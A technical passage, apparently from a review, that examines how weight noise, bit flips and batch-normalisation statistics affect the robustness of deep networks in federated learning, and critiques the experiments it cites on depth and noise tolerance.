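α and β are the smallest and largest fractions of a signal that the activation function lets through, and κ limits how unevenly a matrix can stretch different vectors. When α = β and κ = 1, this reduces to the chain. When κ = 2, the bound gains an extra factor of four per layer and soon becomes too large to be useful.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a 2-layer and a 16-layer network on MNIST, then changed all layers by the same relative amount along the gradient. The loss grew almost exponentially with the size of the change in the 16-layer network, and much more slowly in the 2-layer network. Because changes along the gradient are coordinated across layers, the result supports the aligned column of the table but doesn't show the effect of independent noise.

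### Why real networks depart from the chain

In a real network, unlike in such a chain, each layer handles many numbers at once, signals can bypass layers, and a change in the scores matters only if it changes the predicted class.

With a skip connection, a layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If the correction is a tenth as large as the input, an error of 1.5% in the correction changes the layer's output by only 0.14%. Over 121 such layers, aligned errors compound to 18%, compared with 506% without skip connections. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by rewriting a network with skip connections as an equivalent plain network. The equivalent network has large weights, so noise of a given absolute size affects it less. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block,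 which gives both early features and any errors in them a short path to later layers.

Whether a wider network is less sensitive to parameter errors depends on how the size of those errors changes with width. If a unit has h inputs of typical size z and each weight has an independent error of size ε, the errors partly cancel and the unit's output is off by about εz√h. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) considers a perturbation of fixed total size. Spreading it over a layer's h² weights makes ε proportional to 1/h, so the output error shrinks as 1/√h. Weights are typically about 1/√h in size at the start of training, so noise proportional to the weights gives the same output error at any width. If a faulty client adds noise with a fixed σ to every parameter, the output error grows as √h.

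A normalisation layer can cancel a uniform change in scale, but batch normalisation may fail to do so when its stored averages no longer match the activations.

The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. The prediction stays the same if every score changes by less than half the margin. It also stays the same if all scores shrink by the same factor. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), shrinking every weight by 20% therefore changes no predictions, even with 121 layers, where the scores shrink almost to zero. With bias terms or stored normalisation averages, the scores do not all shrink by the same factor, so predictions can change.

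Noise does more harm on harder tasks, perhaps because they tend to leave smaller margins. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) reports that ResNet-34, a 34-layer network with skip connections, lost more than 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet even with relative noise of only about 1.2% in all layers. Accuracy on ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes, was much more sensitive to noise than accuracy on CIFAR-10.

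An error in an early layer passes through more of the network. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), noise of magnitude 0.25 in the first layer of a convolutional network cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same noise in the fifth layer lowered accuracy by barely 0.02.

In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) found the same order in small MNIST networks with up to three hidden layers of 20 units, although they added noise to the activations instead of the weights. They attribute this order to the weight matrices after the noisy layer, each of which multiplies the noise variance by 13 to 24 in their deepest network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks use the sigmoid activation function, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so the sigmoid in each later hidden layer divides the variance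 of small noise by at least 16.

The 2019 work on phase-change memory found that the last layer, like the early ones, was among the most sensitive. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. When a large network had learned an easy task, only a few layers were critical, and how far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict how much damage the reset did. A corrupted update of random weights replaces every layer at once, so tolerance to resetting a single layer offers little protection against it.

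### Weight noise in trained networks

Most measurements of how weight noise affects networks come from research on analog chips, which can't store weights exactly because they represent them as physical quantities such as electrical conductance. Researchers simulate the chip by adding noise to a trained network and testing it without further training. The effect is similar to a corrupted update shifting a finished model.

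Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, tested standard networks on ImageNet. In one set of tests, they multiplied each weight by one plus a random number whose mean was the noise scale. At a scale of 0.06, the weights grew by about 6% on average, so the errors were largely aligned. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the researchers kept the noise but recalculated batch normalisation's stored averages.

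| Network | Scale 0.02 | Scale 0.04 | Scale 0.06 | Scale 0.06, averages recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.5 | 65.7 | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.9 | 56.9 | 19.5 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 73.8 | 52.9 | 9.3 | 76.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 75.1 | 59.2 | 23.4 | 76.0 |

Tsai and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more susceptible to noise. The results support this at noise scales of 0.04 and 0.06, but at 0.02 the deepest ResNet is still more accurate than the two shallower ones. After the stored averages are recalculated, it is also the most accurate of the three at 0.06. Most of the damage therefore came from outdated stored averages, and the noisy weights themselves still worked.

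The wide network also behaved roughly as the calculation for width suggests. With noise proportional to the weights, it did slightly better than ResNet-50, which has the same depth. When Tsai and colleagues instead added noise of the same absolute scale, 0.0003 on average, to every weight, its accuracy fell to 3.3%, compared with 24.6% for ResNet-50.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy and Resiliency of Analog Compute-in-Memory Inference Engines*, obtained the opposite result for depth. They trained two Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, added independent zero-mean noise to the weights, and tested 50 noisy copies of each network. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the five highest scores. Noise levels are percentages of the full range of the weights, so the relative perturbation is several times larger. At 6% noise, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 45.0% in the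 16-layer network, but only from 94.4% to 71.0% in the 28-layer one. At 14%, both failed completely. The deeper network also had more than twice as many weights, 36.5 million against 17.1 million, so depth may not be the reason it did better.

In *Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices*, Fagbohungbe and Qian (2020) added independent noise to all weights of three ImageNet networks, in proportion to the spread of the weights in each layer. These were the accuracies in per cent:

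| Network | Parameters | No noise | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 93 | 92 | 69 | 24 |
| ShuffleNet | 2 million | 89 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

VGG16, the shallowest, lost no accuracy at 10% noise, although the same noise would change the output of a chain of 16 layers by 42%. Depth can't explain why ShuffleNet collapsed at 1% noise while ResNet50 barely changed, because they have a similar number of layers. Fagbohungbe and Qian suggest the number of parameters as an explanation. Batch normalisation could also help explain VGG16's resistance to noise, since ResNet50 and ShuffleNet use it and this VGG16 does not.

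They also conclude that deeper networks are more robust in general, but they base this on a different test, in which they added noise to one layer at a time and averaged the resulting accuracy over all layers. By this measure, deeper ResNets lost less accuracy than shallower ones on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. However, one layer is a much smaller part of a 113-layer network than of a 40-layer one. When Fagbohungbe and Qian added noise to more and more layers of ResNet50, accuracy fell towards zero. An averaged federated model has errors in all its layers, so the tests with noise in all weights are the relevant ones.

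Each of these experiments changes the parameter count, the block design or the use of batch normalisation along with depth, and the kind of noise differs between experiments. They therefore do not support a general rule that deep networks are more sensitive to weight noise.

### Bit errors

A fault in memory or transmission can also flip single bits. Unlike Gaussian noise, this leaves most weights unchanged but may change a few enormously. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the leading bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A plain average would pass such a value on to the shared model however many clients took part. In an 8-bit integer format, a single flip changes a weight by at most about half its possible range.

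The number format can matter more than the architecture. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to flip bits in a memory chip holding the weights of ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11. Accuracy fell sharply with floating-point weights. Integer weights were more robust, especially in the larger networks, and 8-bit integers offered the best compromise. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) found that limiting weights to a narrow range during training also improves robustness, and attributes this to the network having to spread its decisions redundantly over many weights.

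There is little hardware evidence on the effect of depth. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports what happened when pulses were aimed at a small AI accelerator while it ran one of three networks. The rate of persistent faults was 24% for ResNet-18, 31% for ResNet-50 and 19% for VGG-11. If each rate is based on 256 trials, the difference between the two ResNets is less than two standard errors. VGG-11, the shallowest network, had the lowest rate of persistent faults but the highest failure rate, at 40% compared with 19% for each ResNet.

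### Flat and sharp minima

Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can also differ in sensitivity, because training may have ended in different places. At a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly when the parameters move away. At a sharp minimum it rises quickly. A common definition of sharpness at θ is the largest increase in the loss F within a distance ρ:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) − F(θ)

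For a one-parameter loss with curvature a, this equals aρ²/2 at the minimum. In the earlier two-client example, client 2 has four times the curvature of client 1, so its minimum is four times as sharp.

Sharpness under this definition depends on how the parameters are scaled, a well-known weakness that Neyshabur and colleagues point out. For example, a network with two weights that computes b·ReLU(a·x) gives the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But an error of 0.1 in b changes the output by 10% in the first version and by 100% in the second. Rescaling the weights can therefore make a network look sharper without changing its predictions. Measuring relative perturbations layer by layer avoids this problem, because a 10% error in b changes the output by 10% in both versions. Using a single relative perturbation for the whole network does not, because the larger weights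 dominate the total.

Despite this objection, sharpness still matters for corrupted updates, because a faulty client that adds the same σ to every parameter will do more damage to the version with b = 0.1. But sharpness alone can't show whether one architecture is inherently more fragile than another.

Wan and colleagues trained their networks toward flat regions by computing each gradient as an average over randomly perturbed copies of the network. This raised the accuracy of their 28-layer network from 71.0% to 88.5% at 6% noise, and from 14.4% to 61.7% at 10%, but somewhat lowered its accuracy without noise. The 17.5-point gain at 6% noise is not far below the 26-point gap between the two network depths they tested.

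Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) prepares for the worst nearby error instead of a random one. Each training step has two parts, where η is the learning rate:

1. Move from θ a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to θ̂ = θ + ρ∇F(θ)/‖∇F(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient at θ̂, return to θ and take the step from there: θ ← θ − η∇F(θ̂).

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes two gradient computations per step instead of one. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares SAM with training under random weight noise. SAM protected better against small errors but did poorly against large ones. The paper attributes the poor results to gradients that vanish because the loss landscape is uneven.

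### Sharpness-aware training with noisy updates

Jin, Xiao and Li (2025) brought SAM into federated learning in *Robust Federated Learning against Model Perturbation in Edge Networks*. Their method, SMRFL, is FedAvg with SAM steps in place of ordinary local steps. They assume that accidental noise affects nearly all clients throughout training, distorting both the models that clients send to the server (uplink) and the shared model on its way to the clients (downlink).

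They trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise strengths of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12. For the small network, they reported these strengths as 8, 11 and 14 decibels above the model parameters. If the decibels compare noise power with parameter power, even the weakest noise was about 2.5 times as large as the parameters in amplitude.

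The comparison of client data covers only MNIST, with a strength of 0.06. Accuracies are in per cent, and α is the Dirichlet parameter.

| Noise | Method | α = 0.05 | α = 0.3 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplink | FedAvg | 90.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Uplink | SMRFL | 96.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Downlink | FedAvg | 89.2 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Downlink | SMRFL | 94.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| Both | FedAvg | 88.3 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
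| Both | SMRFL | 92.7 | 97.9 | 98.3 |

Downlink noise did more harm than uplink noise of the same strength, probably because the server averages uplink noise before anyone uses the model. Averaging over ten clients would shrink independent noise to about a third of its size. Downlink noise reaches each client at full strength, and the client then computes its gradients at the wrong parameters. SCAFFOLD was less accurate than FedAvg in eight of the nine combinations of noise and client data, and with both kinds of noise at α = 0.05 it reached only 80.3%.

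SMRFL gained between 4 and 6 points over FedAvg at α = 0.05, but less than 2 points with IID data. Noise resistance may not explain all of these gains, because the comparison has no noise-free runs and SAM may work better on skewed data regardless of noise. The noise may also have been too large for SAM to protect against. SMRFL worked best on MNIST with a SAM radius of ρ = 0.3, but if 0.06 is the standard deviation of the noise per parameter, even a network with 10,000 parameters receives noise of length 6, far outside that radius.

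The convergence proof is similarly limited. Jin and colleagues show that SMRFL converges at a rate of 1/√R over R rounds, as fast as federated learning without noise. But they let ρ, which is also their limit on the size of the noise, shrink at the same rate, so the longer training lasts, the smaller the noise must be for the guarantee to hold.

Noise did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Jin and colleagues attribute to CIFAR-10's more complex data. But they used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the small network for MNIST, so the deeper architecture could equally be responsible.

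## Why batch normalisation is a weak point in federated training

Deep networks usually contain batch normalisation. When Tsai and colleagues added noise to trained ResNets, the layer's outdated stored averages caused most of the damage. In federated training, batch normalisation can fail even without added noise or dishonest clients, because each client normalises with the statistics of its own data and the server's stored averages may not fit any client.

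### The layer in training and in use

A batch normalisation layer treats each channel (the output of one filter) separately. Let x be an activation in that channel. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance of x over the current batch and outputs

y = γ · (x − μ_batch)/√(σ²_batch + ε) + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns along with its weights. After each batch, the layer also updates a stored average, for example by

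μ_stored ← 0.9 · μ_stored + 0.1 · μ_batch

and does the same for the variance. A model in use may receive a single image instead of a batch, so it relies on the stored values:

y = γ · (x − μ_stored)/√(σ²_stored + ε) + β

When all batches come from the same distribution, the two formulas give nearly the same output. FedAvg averages γ, β and both stored values across clients, like any other parameters.

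### Averaged variances are too small

Suppose that two clients have equally many examples, and that the same channel has these statistics on their data:

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Client 2 | 4 | 1 |
| FedAvg's stored values | 2 | 1 |
| Pooled data | 2 | 5 |

FedAvg gets the mean right but leaves out the variance between the clients' means. If client k holds the share pₖ of the data, the correct variance is

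σ² = Σₖ pₖ · [σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²]

which gives 1 + 4 = 5.

With γ = 1 and β = 0, each client's normalised activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 during training. When the model is in use, it normalises with FedAvg's stored values, so client 1's activations centre on −2 and client 2's on +2, and the pooled activations have a standard deviation of 2.24. If the activations are normally distributed and a ReLU follows, about half of client 1's activations pass through the ReLU during training, but only about 2% do in use. The next layer therefore receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

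Storing the correct variance reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. Client 1's activations would then centre on −0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.45, which still differs from their distribution in training. To remove the mismatch, the clients would have to train with the shared statistics as well.

The example also assumes that both clients compute their statistics with the same weights. In FedAvg, each client's weights change during local training, so the server combines averaged weights with statistics from several different models. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the two errors separately in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*. In their method, clients compute the statistics with the shared weights before local training, and the server combines them with a formula like the one above. This reached 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Simply averaging the variances lowered accuracy only to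 77.9%, but collecting the statistics while the local weights were changing lowered it to 72.3%. The missing variance therefore mattered little in this test, which used a small network with three normalisation layers and moderate label skew. The method also uses the shared statistics during training, so errors in them may do more harm than in ordinary batch normalisation.

### The fault in the backward pass

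Batch statistics also affect the gradients, because changing one activation changes the batch's mean and variance and therefore the output for every other example. Let g be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its normalised activation x̂. With γ = 1 and ε = 0, the layer passes back

(1/σ) · [g − mean(g) − x̂ · mean(g · x̂)]

where the means run over the batch.

Suppose every example at client 1 would benefit from a lower output (g = 1) and every example at client 2 from a higher one (g = −1). If client 1 normalises with its own data, mean(g) is 1 and mean(g · x̂) is 0, so the gradient is zero. If the earlier layers lowered all of client 1's activations equally, the batch mean would fall by the same amount, and subtracting it would cancel the change. The same happens at client 2.

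On the pooled data, mean(g) is zero, and the bracket averages 0.2 for client 1's examples and −0.2 for client 2's. Central training would therefore move the two groups apart, but federated training gives the earlier layers no signal to do so.

This fault is separate from client drift, since it arises even if each client takes only one local step. When the clients' data differ and the model uses batch normalisation, averaging the clients' models after one full-batch step each generally no longer gives the same model as one step on the pooled data.

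*Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?* (Wang, Shi and Chang, 2023) analyses how mismatched batch statistics affect FedAvg's convergence. Its upper bound on the remaining gradient includes a mismatch term that doesn't shrink with more rounds. The bound allows for a biased result but doesn't prove that every network ends up with one. The paper also shows that giving all clients the same mean and variance is generally not enough, because the gradients with respect to these statistics still differ.

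Their remedy, FedTAN, corrects both the forward and backward passes in the first local step of each round. Clients and server exchange the statistics layer by layer during the forward pass, and the gradients with respect to those statistics during the backward pass. For ResNet-20, this adds only about 1% to the data sent, but it needs 3L + 1 exchanges per round, where L is the number of normalisation layers. A network with 20 such layers would need 61 exchanges instead of one, which would be slow for phones on unreliable connections.

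They tested it on CIFAR-10 with five clients, each holding either a random mix of the ten classes or only two of them. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | IID | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with batch normalisation | 91.4 | 45.9 |
| Shared statistics in the forward pass only | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| FedTAN | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| FedAvg with group normalisation | 88.4 | 82.7 |
| FedBN | 90.7 | 19.5 |
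| SiloBN | 91.3 | 19.4 |

On the skewed data, correcting the forward pass recovered 30 points and correcting the backward pass a further 12.

### The early evidence

Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, had already found that more frequent communication didn't solve the problem. When each of five clients held two CIFAR-10 classes, ResNet-20 was 39 percentage points less accurate than with IID data, even though the clients synchronised after every training step. The other networks with batch normalisation had the same problem.

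To look for the cause, they compared the batch means of two clients in the first layer of a small network, BN-LeNet. The means differed by 6% to 61% of their average with skewed labels, depending on the channel, and by 1% to 5% with IID data.

Replacing batch normalisation in BN-LeNet with group normalisation raised accuracy on the skewed data to 79.2% with synchronisation after every step, as high as with IID data. With FedAvg and 20 local steps, the network still lost 8.9 points, compared with 28.7 points for batch normalisation. Group normalisation therefore removed the loss caused by batch normalisation, but not the loss from less frequent communication.

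In 2021, Li, Diao and colleagues compared VGG-9, a nine-layer network, with the 50-layer ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The two networks usually reached similar final accuracy, but ResNet-50 trained less stably. Li, Diao and colleagues attribute this to averaging its batch normalisation layers. That is plausible, but ResNet-50 is also much deeper and has skip connections, which could also explain the difference, and the comparison didn't include a ResNet-50 with another kind of normalisation.

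A better test changes only the normalisation layer. *FedOS* (Mohamad, Neubert and Argayo, 2022) did this with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation improved accuracy when clients had similar class mixes, but gave worse results than no normalisation when the mixes differed widely (low Dirichlet α). Like the BN-LeNet results, this shows that batch normalisation can cause problems in a shallow network too. We therefore can't attribute the difference between a shallow network without batch normalisation and a deep network with it to depth.

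### Group and layer normalisation

Group normalisation divides a layer's channels into groups. For each example, it computes one mean and one variance per group, across the group's channels and all image positions. The calculation involves no other examples, so it is the same in training and in use, and the layer needs no stored averages. The method is layer normalisation if all channels form a single group, and instance normalisation if each channel is its own group.

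Both faults described above then disappear. The server has no statistics to average, and averaging one full-batch step from each client again gives the same result as one step on the pooled data. Clients can still drift during longer local training, as in the FedAvg result of Hsieh and colleagues.

Group normalisation can reduce accuracy when the data are similar. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wang, Shi and Chang, its accuracy was 3 points lower than batch normalisation's with IID data. Group size also matters, and Hsieh and colleagues chose the size that worked best for their network. Layer normalisation's drawback is that it treats all channels in a layer as equally important.

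Many researchers now replace batch normalisation without testing it first. *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* (2025) uses group normalisation in ResNet-20, citing earlier evidence that batch normalisation does badly with label skew. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) does the same in a network with only 30,018 parameters, on the grounds that averaged statistics can corrupt a batch normalisation layer even when all clients are honest. Its code includes a test that the model contains no such layer. Neither choice is new evidence that group normalisation works better.

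### Keeping normalisation on the client

Another option is to stop averaging the statistics. In SiloBN, each client keeps its own stored means and variances but shares γ and β. In FedBN, each client also keeps its own γ and β. In both methods, the server averages the rest of the network, so each client has a slightly different model.

This suits feature shift. If two hospitals' scanners produce images of different brightness, each hospital's own statistics can compensate for its scanner. But a hospital that did not take part in training has no statistics of its own, and the server has no complete model to give it.

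The accuracies of about 19% in the table above mostly reflect how the methods were tested. Each client had seen only two classes, but its model was tested on all ten. A model that perfectly recognises two of ten equally common classes, and no others, scores 20%. Both methods did well on the clients' own data, but they are unsuitable when every client needs a model that recognises all classes. The result is weak evidence of how they would perform across hospitals with different scanners and a similar mix of diagnoses.

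Wang, Shi and Chang also tested feature shift, with four clients whose photographs came from different sources. FedBN generalised better to the other sources than models trained without sharing, but not as well as FedTAN.

### Freezing the statistics

Clients can also train with fixed statistics. In FixBN, they use ordinary batch normalisation in the first stage of training, then freeze the stored means and variances and normalise with them in the second. The layer then performs the same calculation in training and in use, and the gradients no longer depend on which other examples are in the batch. FedTAN has a similar variant, which runs the full method for some rounds, then freezes the statistics and continues with FedAvg.

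Freezing the statistics works only if they are good before they are frozen. In tests by Chen and colleagues, FixBN was usually slightly better than ordinary batch normalisation. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, it raised accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% with strong label skew. A method that normalises with running averages throughout training reached only 3.8% in the same setting. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to unreliable shared statistics.

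Small differences between these methods may not mean much. For what appears to be the same experiment on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report 77.3% for FixBN in one table and 75.7% in another.

*Stratify* (2025) instead computes the statistics from sums over all the clients' examples in a batch. For the two clients above, this would give the correct variance of 5, but the clients must communicate at every normalisation layer.

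### Where batch normalisation still does well

Chen and colleagues made the widest recent comparison of batch and group normalisation. In all their tests, ten clients took part in each round. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and α is the Dirichlet parameter.

| Data and network | Clients | Batch size | α | Batch norm. | Group norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 100 | 4 | 0.6 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
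| CIFAR-10, small network | 1,000 | 4 | 0.6 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 100 | 2 | 0.6 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 100 | 32 | 0.6 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 100 | 64 | 0.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 100 | 64 | 0.1 | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 500 | 64 | 0.05 | 21.6 | 14.9 |

On CIFAR-100, batch normalisation did better than group normalisation with batches of 8 or more images but worse with batches of 4 or fewer, because the mean and variance of so few images are unreliable. Batch normalisation lost less accuracy than group normalisation as the number of clients grew.

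Some of these comparisons may understate what group normalisation can do. Chen and colleagues used two groups throughout instead of choosing the best number for each network. They also started from pretrained networks in the CIFAR-100 tests of ResNet-50 and VGG-19. If the pretraining used batch normalisation, replacing it would put group normalisation at a disadvantage.

Even so, these results differ greatly from those of Wang, Shi and Chang, where batch normalisation was 37 points behind. One likely reason is that their five clients had no classes in common, so each client's statistics described a different pair of classes. A Dirichlet split usually leaves some overlap. But the two studies also used different networks, numbers of clients and learning rates, so they don't establish how much skew batch normalisation can tolerate. Batch normalisation is a reasonable choice when clients have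 overlapping classes and can use moderate-sized batches, but a poor one when each client holds classes that no other client has.

### How a corrupted update could act through the same layer

A corrupted update changes the weights of the shared model, and therefore its activations. The stored averages still describe the activations from before the update. When the model is in use, batch normalisation only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds another, so it can't correct the change.

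Suppose one of ten clients reverses the signs of its weights, which shrinks the averaged weights by a fifth. A channel that had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 now has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.6. If the stored values remain at 5 and 2, the normalised activations have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. If the layer recomputed its statistics, it would cancel the change completely. Group normalisation would also cancel a uniform shrinkage of the weights, because it computes its statistics for each image, but it would not cancel independent noise.

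The mismatch can build up with depth. In a plain chain of layers, the differences between images shrink repeatedly until they nearly disappear. The shifts in the mean do not vanish in the same way, so the network may produce almost the same output for every image. Skip connections should weaken this effect, and DenseNet121 has them, but it also uses batch normalisation throughout.

Further training by honest clients gradually repairs the stored averages. With the update rule above, 59% of the old value remains after 5 local steps, but only 0.5% after 50. A model is therefore most exposed right after the server averages in the corrupted update, or when local training is short.

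The corrupted client can also damage the stored values directly. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to everything it sends, averaging over ten clients reduces this to 0.01. A stored variance of 0.001 then becomes negative almost half the time, and the layer has to take the square root of a negative number. The server can easily detect negative variances, but not variances that are wrong but positive.

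The best support for the mechanism is that Tsai and colleagues restored their noisy ResNets by recalculating the stored averages. But those networks were trained centrally, and the federated experiments described in this section involved only honest clients, so the mechanism still needs testing for corrupted updates in federated learning.

The evidence that errors build up with depth is also mixed. Chen and colleagues argue that averaged variances cause larger errors in networks with more batch normalisation layers. Replacing ordinary batch normalisation with their method raised accuracy more in the deeper ResNet (5.8 points in ResNet-50, 4.2 in ResNet-18) but slightly less in the deeper VGG (0.5 points in VGG-19, 0.7 in VGG-11).

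A direct test would be to average a corrupted update into a model, measure its accuracy, then recalculate the stored averages on clean data and measure again. Any accuracy recovered would have been lost because the statistics were outdated, and the remaining loss would be due to the damaged weights.

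## The experiment comparing a two-layer network with DenseNet121

In 2025, Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay tested how the two networks in their main experiments react to corrupted updates by adding noise in proportion to each network's parameters during federated training. The two-layer network tolerated noise half as large as its parameters, while noise at 1.5% of parameter size was enough to disturb DenseNet121. But the two networks also had different tasks, clients and optimisers.

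The August 2026 paper by Konstantin and colleagues repeats the description of this test, and its FedAvg results on the two datasets match the earlier ones to the first decimal place, so they are reprinted from the same runs and aren't independent confirmation. The paper adds results for three more datasets and details about the data.

### The two tasks

The small network has two convolutional layers and classifies 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and letters from FEMNIST into 62 classes. Each of the eight clients has data from its own group of writers, and this grouping probably evens out some of the differences in handwriting.

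DenseNet121 classifies small patches of stained lymph node tissue from the Camelyon17 dataset by whether they contain a tumour. Each of the five clients is a hospital. The hospitals used three types of scanner, made by 3DHistech, Philips and Hamamatsu, and their images differ visibly. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay chose DenseNet121 because it is common on the dataset's official leaderboard.

Both networks trained for 12 rounds, with one pass over the local data per round, batches of 32 images and a learning rate of 0.001.

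### The noise and its effect

A corrupted client trains normally, then multiplies each of its parameters by a random factor before sending them:

θ̃ = θ · (1 + (s/100) · z), with z ~ N(0, 1)

Each parameter gets its own random draw of z, and the scaling factor s is the relative perturbation in per cent. At s = 50, a parameter typically changes by half its size. At s = 120, the typical change is larger than the parameter itself, and about one parameter in five changes sign, compared with practically none at s = 1.5.

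Because the noise is proportional to each network's own parameters, it suits a comparison of architectures better than noise with a fixed σ.

Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay tried four values of s on FEMNIST, with one to three corrupted clients. On Camelyon17, they tried much smaller values, with one or two corrupted clients. After every round, they measured accuracy on each client's validation data and plotted the mean.

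On FEMNIST, training remained stable when s was about 50. At about 120 it began to become unstable, even with a single corrupted client, and at about 150 accuracy fell clearly, especially with three corrupted clients. On Camelyon17, training was already noticeably unstable at s = 1.5.

They judged stability from the curves and set no numerical threshold, so the factor of 80 between 120 and 1.5 is only a rough measure. It compares the first signs of instability in the two-layer network with a noticeable disturbance in DenseNet121, which might have become unstable below 1.5.

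Averaging dilutes the noise. With equal weights, one corrupted client in eight at s = 120 leaves relative noise of about 15% in the shared model, while one in five at s = 1.5 leaves about 0.3%. The noise in the shared model therefore differs by a factor of 50, whereas the values of s differ by a factor of 80.

### What else differed

| | FEMNIST | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 62 characters | Tumour or no tumour |
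| Clients | 8 groups of writers | 5 hospitals |
| Client heterogeneity | Lowest of five datasets | Highest of five datasets |
| Network | Two convolutional layers | DenseNet121 |
| Normalisation | None mentioned | Batch normalisation |
| Optimiser | Adam | SGD with momentum |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The ranking by client heterogeneity comes from Konstantin and colleagues. It fits their measurements of how similarly the clients' models respond to the same images, in which Camelyon17 scored lowest. Those measurements depend on the networks as well as the data, so an unstable network could make the hospitals look more different than they are. But the hospitals do use different scanners, and the 2025 paper describes training on Camelyon17 as "inherently less stable" for this reason.

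Differences between the hospitals' data and batch normalisation may also compound each other's effects, because the averaged statistics in DenseNet121's batch normalisation layers may not fit any hospital's data. Shallow networks with batch normalisation have the same weakness, so depth is not necessarily the cause.

The optimiser matters because honest clients undo some of the noise when they train between rounds. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so parameters with small gradients hardly move. Adam rescales each parameter's step, so it can move these parameters much further at the same learning rate. The small network may have recovered faster because it trained with Adam, but the experiment did not test this.

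The tasks are also hard to compare. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 1.6% with 62 equally common classes and 50% with two, so the same percentage-point drop in accuracy means different things on the two datasets.

The experiment trains each network on a different dataset with a different optimiser, so it cannot isolate the effect of architecture. That would require training both networks on both datasets with the same optimiser.

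### Does more noise do more damage?

If noise is what harms DenseNet121, more noise should harm it more. The main experiments can test this because they used s = 120.5 on FEMNIST and s = 1.5 on Camelyon17 and raised the number of corrupted clients step by step. Since the clients' errors are independent, the noise in the average grows with the square root of that number. The table shows the noise this implies and FedAvg's mean test accuracy ± standard deviation, all in per cent.

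| Corrupted clients | Noise in average, FEMNIST | Accuracy, FEMNIST | Noise in average, Camelyon17 | Accuracy, Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 86.0 ± 8.3 | 0.30 | 58.8 ± 14.2 |
| 2 | 21 | 84.7 ± 7.3 | 0.42 | 61.6 ± 18.2 |
| 3 | 26 | 75.0 ± 5.8 | 0.52 | 59.5 ± 17.6 |
| 4 | 30 | 59.4 ± 5.5 | 0.60 | 58.3 ± 18.5 |
| 5 | 34 | 68.1 ± 8.0 | – | – |
| 6 | 37 | 25.0 ± 1.2 | – | – |
| 7 | 40 | 31.2 ± 4.9 | – | – |

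On FEMNIST, accuracy falls overall as the noise grows, although five corrupted clients did less harm than four, and seven less than six. Going from one corrupted client to four doubles the noise and lowers accuracy by 27 points.

The noise also doubles on Camelyon17 between one client and four, but accuracy stays between 58.3% and 61.6%. These differences are too small to be meaningful given standard deviations of 14 to 18 points.

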